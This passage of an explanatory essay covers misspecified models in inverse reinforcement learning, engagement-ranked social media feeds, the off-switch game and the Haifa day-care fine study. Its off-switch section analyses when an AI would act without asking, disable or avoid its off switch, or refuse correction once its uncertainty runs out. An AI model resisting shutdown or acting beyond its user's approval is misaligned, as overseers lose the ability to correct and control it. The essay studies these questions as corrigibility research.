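Watching her for another thousand nights would only make the observer more certain of the 1.39. Changing β wouldn't help. With β = 2 the inferred difference is 0.69 and with β = 0.5 it is 2.77, so the observer always concludes that she values the episode more. The observer needs the right account of how she chooses. If it knew that she counts tomorrow at a fifth of its value, and that the episode is worth 2, it would infer from the same odds that the rested morning is worth about 3.1, which is close to the truth.

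The name for this kind of error is misspecification, a mismatch between the model used to interpret behaviour and the process that produced it.

### How much a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the loss of accuracy in simulations, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the observer's answers. They generated 20 small worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and simulated people who each pursued one of 64 possible reward functions. Some were perfectly rational. The others each had one flaw of adjustable strength, such as choosing noisily, looking only a few steps ahead, overestimating their luck, or feeling losses more than gains, as in prospect theory. The observer saw up to 30 steps at a time and calculated the probability of each reward function.

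When the observer knew about a person's flaw, it often inferred what they wanted better than if they had been perfectly rational. This was true of every type of flaw, at some strength, except the one based on prospect theory. For example, a perfectly rational person who slightly prefers tea to coffee takes tea every time, and so does one who can't stand coffee. A noisy chooser might take tea 60% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so the observer can infer how strong the preference is.

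Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned well ahead merged into traffic in similar ways regardless of how much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. Among drivers who planned only a few steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. Watching these short-sighted drivers was as informative as narrowing the four reward functions down to two.

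When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the flaws themselves did when the observer knew about them. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far off for them to consider, and the observer concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

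Even with an imperfect model of the person's flaw, the observer often did better than it would have with the Boltzmann assumption. This was true when it knew the type of flaw but not its strength, and when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. These results are encouraging, but each simulated person had only one flaw, and real people have many at once.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approached the question mathematically and proved which errors the standard models tolerate:

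- The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no error at all.
- The Boltzmann model leads to the right best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other.
- The Boltzmann model ranks all courses of action correctly only if the sole error is in β.
- No standard model is safe against a wrong discount rate (the rate at which rewards lose value with delay) or a wrong account of what each action leads to.

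The woman with the series fails the second condition because going to bed is best for her, but she does it on only 20% of nights. If she went to bed on 60% of nights, the observer would misjudge the size of the difference but still correctly infer what is best for her.

These results treat an inferred reward function as either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate may not lead to nearly correct conclusions, although they had presumed a year earlier that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways, with unrelated functions about 0.5 apart. Even a tiny error in the discount rate, or about what actions lead to, can put the inferred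 function about 0.5 away from the true one. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including Boltzmann rationality, a tiny error in recording the behaviour can push the distance almost to 1.

An example shows how a small error in the discount rate can do so much damage. Suppose the observer assumes that a person values a reward one step away at 0.90 of its full value. The observer could add to its reward function a bonus of 900 for entering a certain corridor and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The discounted penalty is also 900, so the two cancel and the predicted behaviour doesn't change. No observation can therefore show whether they belong in the reward function. But if the person's real rate is 0.91, the discounted penalty is 910, and each trip through the corridor appears to have a net value of −10. If everything else in the reward function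 is worth 1 or 2, an assistant that used it with the real rate would give up several other rewards to keep the person out of the corridor.

If someone picks one of two options 50.1% of the time and an observer records 49.9%, this small recording error reverses the preference the observer infers. The mistake hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but it matters a great deal if they have a strong preference and were choosing carelessly.

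These theorems describe worst cases, and proving them takes only one peculiar reward function, such as one that gives a bonus of 900 for entering a corridor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true reward function isn't among them. Chan and colleagues averaged over 64 fairly ordinary reward functions, which is probably why their observer did well with a roughly correct model. The theorems are a problem mainly for anyone who wants a guarantee, as a developer might before letting a system act on its inferences unsupervised.

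### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann found that an observer cannot infer the behavioural model along with the rewards by looking for the simplest combination that fits. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

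Simplicity is the natural way to choose among these combinations, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes one. The trouble is that some absurd explanations are very short. For the woman with the series, they include:

- She wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whichever action she takes in each situation and 0 to the rest.
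- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward function gives −1 to whichever action she takes and 0 to the rest, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Each of these explanations needs a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce her behaviour.

The sensible explanation, that she wants to be rested but is short-sighted at night, also has to describe her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the explanation longer, though they offer this as a conjecture. A full account of a person would have to include many detailed facts about biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

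Even if the sensible explanation were short, there would be a reversed explanation of about the same length, in which she wants to be tired and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. This has been proved, given a reasonable choice of programming language, and it seems a serious problem even without the conjecture. An assistant that found the two explanations equally likely would have no reason to help her rather than hinder her.

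Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which the observer can't learn from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. Friends who see the woman yawning at breakfast will agree that she stayed up too late, not that she enjoys being tired. Asking her doesn't strictly solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour and the observer has to assume that she means it, although most people would be happy to do so.

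### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to write known biases into the behavioural model. This would work for the woman with the series, and Chan and colleagues' results suggest that a rough version is often good enough. But psychologists have described many biases, some only recently, and any list will leave some out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a missing bias still leads to wrong inferences.

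Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the biases from data instead. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, a program that does this needs a starting point, which can be either the assumption that people are nearly rational or training on tasks where what they want is already known. The second option is awkward because someone must first find out what people want in those tasks. Learning the biases also improved very little on assuming Boltzmann rationality, although Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network, which planned less accurately than an exact calculation would have.

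Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer resource rationality, the idea that people make the best use of their limited time and computing power for thinking. On this view, many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts, such as habits, which save the effort of planning. An observer that assumes resource rationality can recognise that a plan failed and still infer the goal behind it. It also gives more weight to decisions that people took their time over. If the woman sat down on Sunday afternoon and chose her bedtimes for the week, the observer would give that choice more weight than what she does at eleven at night.

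Armstrong and Mindermann had already objected that this approach is extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The objection about evolution applies to theories that explain biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems, but it is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, which does not assume particular goals. The practical difficulty remains, because the modeller needs an independent measure of how much effort thinking takes, such as how long people take to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the approach "may" avoid the problem.

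### Are there preferences to find?

All these remedies assume that the person has a settled set of preferences for the observer to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this and argue that people construct preferences when they need them, out of reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty. In their account, a person evaluates the options separately by each value that seems relevant, weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

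People can't always weigh their options against each other. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not regard the two as equally good. Such preferences violate the completeness axiom, so no utility function can represent them. Reward functions also can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because they score one step at a time and the wish depends on what the person said earlier.

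A record of what a person prefers also leaves out why they prefer it. If the woman goes to bed early because she has an exam, an observer that records only a preference for sleep will wrongly predict that she will go to bed early the following week too.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that choices mix a person's values with addiction, fashion and pressure from others. Someone who puts a career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists have proposed leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction, but somebody has to decide which conditions count, and cannot do so from the choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same gap. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also describes a circularity for AI systems that people use every day. If preferences form during the interaction, the system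 helps to produce the signal it is meant to satisfy, and could do well by changing what people want.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how far this criticism has changed the field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they review 94 frequently cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works that are largely about training on human feedback, a method that has utility maximisation built in.

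The obvious reply to the critics is that training needs a numerical score, which a list of reasons doesn't provide. Developers improve a model by adjusting it to raise that score. The critics concede much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and want any replacement to be compact too. Edelman and colleagues describe their own alternative, which represents values together with the reasons behind them, as still mostly theoretical.

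The reply is right that training needs a score, but the score doesn't have to measure how much a person wants something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an assistant to meet standards for a good assistant that are agreed with the people it affects. Developers could turn those standards into scores. Somebody would still have to judge how well each answer meets them, and those judgements would have biases too. But developers wouldn't have to assume that a rater's quick choice reveals what the rater values.

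### A feed that learns from clicks

Social media companies have used inferred preferences on a huge scale for years. A typical feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, for example by liking, replying or lingering. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement. Ranking this way treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the post. This is a behavioural model, and researchers can compare its results with what users say.

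*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. Participants reported their values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds in September and October 2024. A language model then labelled the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

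Replies may explain much of this. The posts people liked and reposted tended to fit their values, but this was barely true of the posts they replied to, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Yet code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post would then see more like it and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If they are right, the feed has the same problem as the observer of the short-sighted woman, and more data will not correct it.

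A user might still want to see posts that clash with their values, perhaps to know what the other side thinks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking people directly. In February 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users the top ten posts from their engagement-based feed, mixed with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed, and asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so time spent and stated wishes lead to different conclusions about what users want.

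Other ways of asking people what they want give similar results. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set their own priorities among values, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order in their engagement feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to put together a news feed for an imaginary user. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the news sources in them were more reliable. However, the study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues selected people whose behaviour already differed from their stated preferences.

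What people say is also an imperfect guide, because they may give answers that sound good. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more for that reason. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated wishes, the top posts were less angry and less hostile to political opponents, but more of them may have been posts that users already agreed with.

Platforms can use both kinds of evidence, and to a small extent they already do. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in the ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so a platform has to predict most of them. It also has to decide how much a survey answer should count relative to a reply, which it can't learn from replies alone, however many it collects.

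## When an AI should let a person switch it off

An AI that is unsure what its user wants can keep watching her, or it can ask. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to a problem in AI safety. An AI that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. They asked what a designer would have to change for the AI to leave the switch alone. They used a utility-based model for design, to work out what an expected utility maximiser would do if it were built with a particular goal and particular beliefs. They weren't trying to predict the behaviour of any existing system.

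### The game

The two players are a person and an AI. The AI's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. The person does know, although she can't write it down as a complete set of instructions. The AI has some action in mind and moves first, with three options:

- Act, without giving her a chance to stop it.
- Switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.
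- Defer, by announcing the action and waiting. She can then let it go ahead or switch the AI off.

Suppose an AI assistant could move its user to a cheaper flight that leaves at six in the morning. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would welcome the change, which would then be worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate the early start, which would make it worth −10. If she always judges correctly, the options compare as follows:

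- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is the best option because she stops the change in exactly the cases where it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person, meaning one who allows an action only if it is good for her, is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Even an AI that is 99% sure she would welcome the flight gains by asking, though only 0.1.

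The AI's uncertainty is essential to this result. If it were certain that the change was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking, and if there were any chance that she would refuse by mistake, it would do better to act without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached the same conclusion using a more realistic model of a person, who sometimes can't tell similar options apart and whose utility the AI has to learn from her choices.

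Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. It needs some uncertainty to be easy to correct, but it would get little done if a designer made it as unsure as possible.

### A person who makes mistakes

People sometimes stop things that would have been good for them and allow things that are bad. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

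Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the AI proposes. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If she errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4, which is still better than acting. Once e exceeds 0.4, deferring is worth less than 2 and the AI does better by acting. This limit equals the 40% chance that the AI is wrong in guessing she would welcome the flight. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, deferring is better only if the person errs less often than the AI would alone. So the more accurate the AI is, the more reliable she has to be. With an AI that is 90% sure, the limit falls to 10%.

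The limit can be much lower if the AI expects a mistake to do little harm. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is about to book a hotel and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything between −10 and 90 to its user. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If the user errs more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

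So far, the user has been equally likely to make either kind of mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, gave good and bad actions separate error rates. In the flight example this gives:

Value of deferring = 6 × (share of good actions she allows) − 4 × (share of bad actions she allows)

| Person | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value of deferring |
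|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Errs at random 40% of the time | 60% | 40% | 2 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If she approves everything, deferring is worth exactly as much as acting, and the switch doesn't protect her from the 40% chance of a flight she hates. Approving too much can't make deferring worth less than acting, so it never gives the AI a reason to disable the switch. But if she stops every bad action and also more than two-thirds of the good ones, deferring is worth less than 2, and the AI does better by acting without asking.

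Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled mistakes with Boltzmann rationality, which makes wrong approvals as likely as wrong refusals when the stakes are equal. If the AI's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is:

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. If her approval doesn't depend on the action's value, s is zero and the AI can't gain by deferring. They called this a very simple kind of error and did not test whether people make it.

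### How people respond to machine advice

Behavioural researchers have studied both kinds of mistake under other names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the game. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, but 114 of their 140 rules required the assistant to ask each time. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, 148 in all, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Another group, which decided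 on every action as it came up, blocked 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions but still let roughly 40% through. Both groups allowed most of the actions the task required.

In the flight example, deferring to a person who allows every good action and 40% of the bad ones is worth 4.4, so the AI still has plenty of reason to ask. Yan's figures may overstate the problem, because some participants may have been happy with actions they hadn't requested.

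People are also slow to notice that an AI gives bad advice. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants found an AI that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless the experimenters told them the right answers. A person with an off switch may get little such feedback, because she never sees how an action she stopped would have turned out.

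A person with access to AI advice may not hold back when she is unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

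Expertise only partly protects people from bad AI advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions. Fluent explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern. However, NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones.

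All this suggests that people approve too much, but when they have already formed an opinion, they approve too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When people's first judgement conflicted with the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

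These people were stubborn, but they still accepted many of the AI's errors because they had often made the same mistake themselves. The AI was right in 77% of cases. Assuming that people who agreed with it from the start kept their answers, they ended up accepting about 82% of its correct judgements and 55% of its wrong ones. If an AI with this record proposed actions worth +10 when right and −10 when wrong, acting would be worth 5.4 on average and deferring to these people about 5.1, so an AI that knew the figures would do slightly better without asking. Deferring would be better if a wrong action were worse than about −13.

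Over-approval is therefore the more realistic worry for an off switch, at least where the person has no independent view of what the AI proposes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* supports this. Advisers arguing for true claims were more persuasive than those arguing for false ones only in live conversation, and only with people already confident of the right answer. Someone supervising an AI that knows much more than she does will seldom start out confident of the right answer.

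Giving people more information doesn't necessarily help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Participants who saw that the two sources agreed followed the AI more, although it was right 75% of the time whether the sources agreed or not. Seeing that the sources disagreed did not change their decisions.

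Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but about 12 points less accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong. That is a poor trade-off for an off switch, which exists for those cases.

### Whether the uncertainty runs out

In the game, the AI can learn about the person's utility only from her decision to allow or stop the action, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose the assistant could learn whether its user minds early flights from another source, such as her past bookings. It could then get the full 6 without asking. Deferring would still be worth 6 − 10e, so any chance of a mistake would make deferring the worse choice. An AI that expects to learn her preference later also has a reason to resist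 being switched off now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, debated this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI that stops deferring does little harm if it has correctly learned what people want. Yudkowsky worries that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from human values, and that the AI would then refuse correction. Russell replied that this could happen only if the AI's initial beliefs gave the truth a probability of zero. With reasonable initial beliefs, he argued, it would stay unsure, act cautiously and ask permission. He added that an AI whose final view was 0.1% off would still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

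Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which can happen long before it is certain. He seems to be right that uncertainty keeps an AI willing to be switched off only while it still has something to learn from the person. Russell's reply moves the problem to the AI's initial beliefs, and his figure of 0.1% is optimistic, given Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error in the observer's model can lead to a very wrong reward function.

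### Whether the AI's model of the person is right

The AI decides whether to defer from its own estimates of how reliable the person is and how good the action is likely to be. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a programming error that reverses a sign, so that the AI assigns a value of +54 to an outcome really worth −50. Instructions to stop don't change this valuation, because the AI is certain of the faulty part. Neth points out that this undermines the purpose of the game. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but if people make mistakes, designers have to specify the AI's initial beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

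Even a correct model of the person may not be enough to make an AI defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) shows that an AI with private information sometimes does best by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) accept that an AI with a perfect model should sometimes disobey a person who makes mistakes, because disobeying would serve that person better. Since real models are imperfect, they advise designers to err on the side of obedience, for example by giving the AI a longer list than it needs of things the person might care about. In their simulations, irrelevant items on the list made the AI more obedient, while leaving out relevant items made it less obedient than it should have been.

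Other designs don't rely on the AI's uncertainty. Carey suggests hard-coding the response to a shutdown instruction so that the AI doesn't weigh up whether to comply. The AI might then have a reason to avoid receiving the instruction, though. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI a small set of separate utility functions in a strict order of priority.

Even an AI that always defers needs someone who will stop its bad actions. If the user approves everything, she gets 2 instead of 6 under any of these designs. The condition that matters in the formal model is that people allow good actions much more often than bad ones. Only behavioural data, not a theorem, can establish whether they do, and the results so far vary with the task and with whether people have a view of their own. A developer would have to measure how often the intended users approve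 good actions and how often they approve bad ones, for example by including actions that should be refused among ordinary requests, as Yan did.

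## A fine for late parents: social norms against prices

In the off-switch game, the user's decision depends only on what an action is worth to her. A parent deciding whether to hurry to a day-care centre may also care what the teacher and the other parents will think. In 1998 two economists arranged for some centres to fine late parents. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that lateness roughly doubled.

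### The experiment

The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late a teacher had to wait with the child for no extra pay. The contract with parents said nothing about lateness. For the first four weeks the researchers only recorded late pick-ups. Six centres, chosen at random, then put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. They added the fines to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was roughly the price of half an hour's babysitting. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres, the control group, never had a fine.

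| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups rose gradually, averaging 12.3 per centre per week in the first four weeks of the fine and then settling at about twice the original level. The small further rise after the fine ended could be due to chance. Most parents were punctual throughout. With about 34 children per centre, the share of pick-ups that were late went from roughly 5% to 11%.

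A simple deterrence model predicts that the fine will reduce lateness. Suppose parents are late whenever the convenience is worth more to them than the penalty. A fine of 10 shekels raises the penalty, so some parents who value the convenience at less than 10 start coming on time, and nobody gains a reason to be late. Parents couldn't escape the fine, because the teachers saw everyone who was late. The model could explain why a small fine had no effect, but not why lateness doubled. It also predicts that lateness will return to its old level when the fine ends.

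### How far the result holds

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks quoted by the economics website Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks, with changes he had suggested, such as letting him phone the managers. Lateness rose again at the six centres with a fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest in families that had often been late before.

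Late pick-ups fell after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a fine at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a drop from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these differences from Haifa might explain the better result, but the town had no control group, so something unrelated to the fine might also explain it.

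*The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. But drivers already knew that running a red light was a punishable offence, and a larger fine didn't change that, whereas the Haifa centres introduced a fine where there had never been one.

In online surveys that asked people what they would do in the day-care situation, a fine made respondents less inclined to be late, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. People may not do what they say they would in an imagined case. Still, the Haifa result is best taken as an example of what a small, new fine can do, rather than as a general rule about fines.

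### What a norm is

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the fine had displaced a social norm. Testing this requires a more exact account of what a norm is.

In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on a conditional preference. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, explain that a person prefers to follow the rule on condition that she holds two beliefs:

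- Other people will follow it (an empirical belief).
- Other people think that one ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

In *Habits of the Mind*, Bicchieri (2012) adds that a norm survives only if enough of the population has these beliefs and the conditional preference. A parent who has them hurries because the other parents are punctual and expect her to be. If she arrives late one day and finds three other parents just arriving, she has less reason to hurry the next day. This could explain why lateness in Haifa built up over several weeks and why it continued after the fine ended. Researchers can test part of this account by asking parents what they believe about each other.

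Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, put norms into a utility function. The utility of an action a is:

U(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the action brings, V is the value the person places on that money, and γ is how much she cares about norms. N(a) is how appropriate people in general consider the action, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

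To measure N, Krupka and Weber had 199 people read about a choice and rate each possible action on a four-point scale. Participants could earn $5 or $10 if their rating of an action matched the most common rating in their session, so they did best by giving the rating they expected from others, whatever their own opinion.

Krupka and Weber tried this on a game in which one person divides $10 with another. In one version, the divider starts with all $10 and can give some away. In the other, both start with $5 and the divider can give or take. Both versions allow the same final amounts, so a utility function that depends only on those amounts predicts the same behaviour in each. But the raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give. Ending up with $8 while the other person had $2 scored −0.44 if the divider had given $2 and −0.67 if the divider had taken $3.

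From these ratings Krupka and Weber predicted that more people would choose an equal split in the taking version, and that those who kept more than half would more often keep everything. Both predictions were right when they had 106 other people play the game for real money. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17% of players split equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version. Among those who kept more than half, 40% kept everything in the giving version and 52% in the taking version.

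These people would give up an estimated $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. In data from two earlier experiments, the same calculation gave $5.68 and $2.67, so the weight people put on norms seems fairly stable but not constant. In one of those experiments, the divider could also leave with the $10 without the other person ever hearing about the game. Raters scored this −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping everything in the ordinary game. When people had this option, they shared about half as much on average.

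In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen (1998) distinguish two logics of action. In a logic of consequences, people compare options by their likely results. In a logic of appropriateness, they ask what someone in their role does in such a situation, without weighing the results. Olsen and March (2004), in *The logic of appropriateness*, add that people follow the rules of a role because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. On this view, a considerate parent doesn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but a customer buys as much extra time as is convenient. The notice about the fine may have led parents to see themselves as customers.

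Gneezy and Rustichini found some support for this in a different experiment, where people received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who were offered an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were offered no extra pay.

### The fine in numbers

Krupka and Weber's formula can reproduce the Haifa result. As an invented example, suppose being late is worth 15 to a parent and she gives the norm a weight γ of 20. For simplicity, let N be −1 for being late and 0 for being on time. She is late only if the total is above zero.

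| Situation | Convenience | Fine | Norm | Total | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 15 | 0 | −20 | −5 | Comes on time |
| Fine added to the norm | 15 | −10 | −20 | −15 | Comes on time |
| Fine replaces the norm | 15 | −10 | 0 | 5 | Comes late |
| Fine removed, norm does not return | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Comes late |
| Fine removed, norm returns | 15 | 0 | −20 | −5 | Comes on time |

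If the norm survives, the fine makes her even less likely to be late, as the deterrence model predicts. The fine can make her late only if the norm loses more than three-quarters of its weight, because she prefers being late only when that weight is below 5. A fine above 15 would keep her punctual even without the norm.

The same fine of 10 deters a parent who values lateness at 8 and never cared about the norm. The effect therefore depends on how many parents of each kind a centre has. In Haifa, the fine must have made more parents late than it made punctual.

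Nobody measured N in Haifa, so the only evidence that the norm lost its weight is the lateness that the loss is supposed to explain. As with the disapproval of the engineer's colleagues, a modeller could choose the size of the loss afterwards to fit any result. Measuring N first would solve this problem, and it is feasible for lateness. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used the rating method on punctuality, comparing people born inside and outside the United States. A researcher could have people rate lateness at a centre with a fine and at one without, and use the difference to predict a fine's effect before anyone introduces it.

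### Whether norms fit inside a utility function

A utility-based explanation can add a term for norms or treat the norm as a Nash equilibrium, in which no one gains by changing only their own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a related view of norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations.

Gneezy and Rustichini sketch an explanation in which a centre can settle into either of two equilibria, punctuality or lateness. When nearly everyone is punctual, a single late parent keeps a teacher at work who could have gone home, but when several parents are late anyway, one more makes almost no difference. The fine may have moved the six centres from punctuality to lateness, in which case removing it would not move them back.

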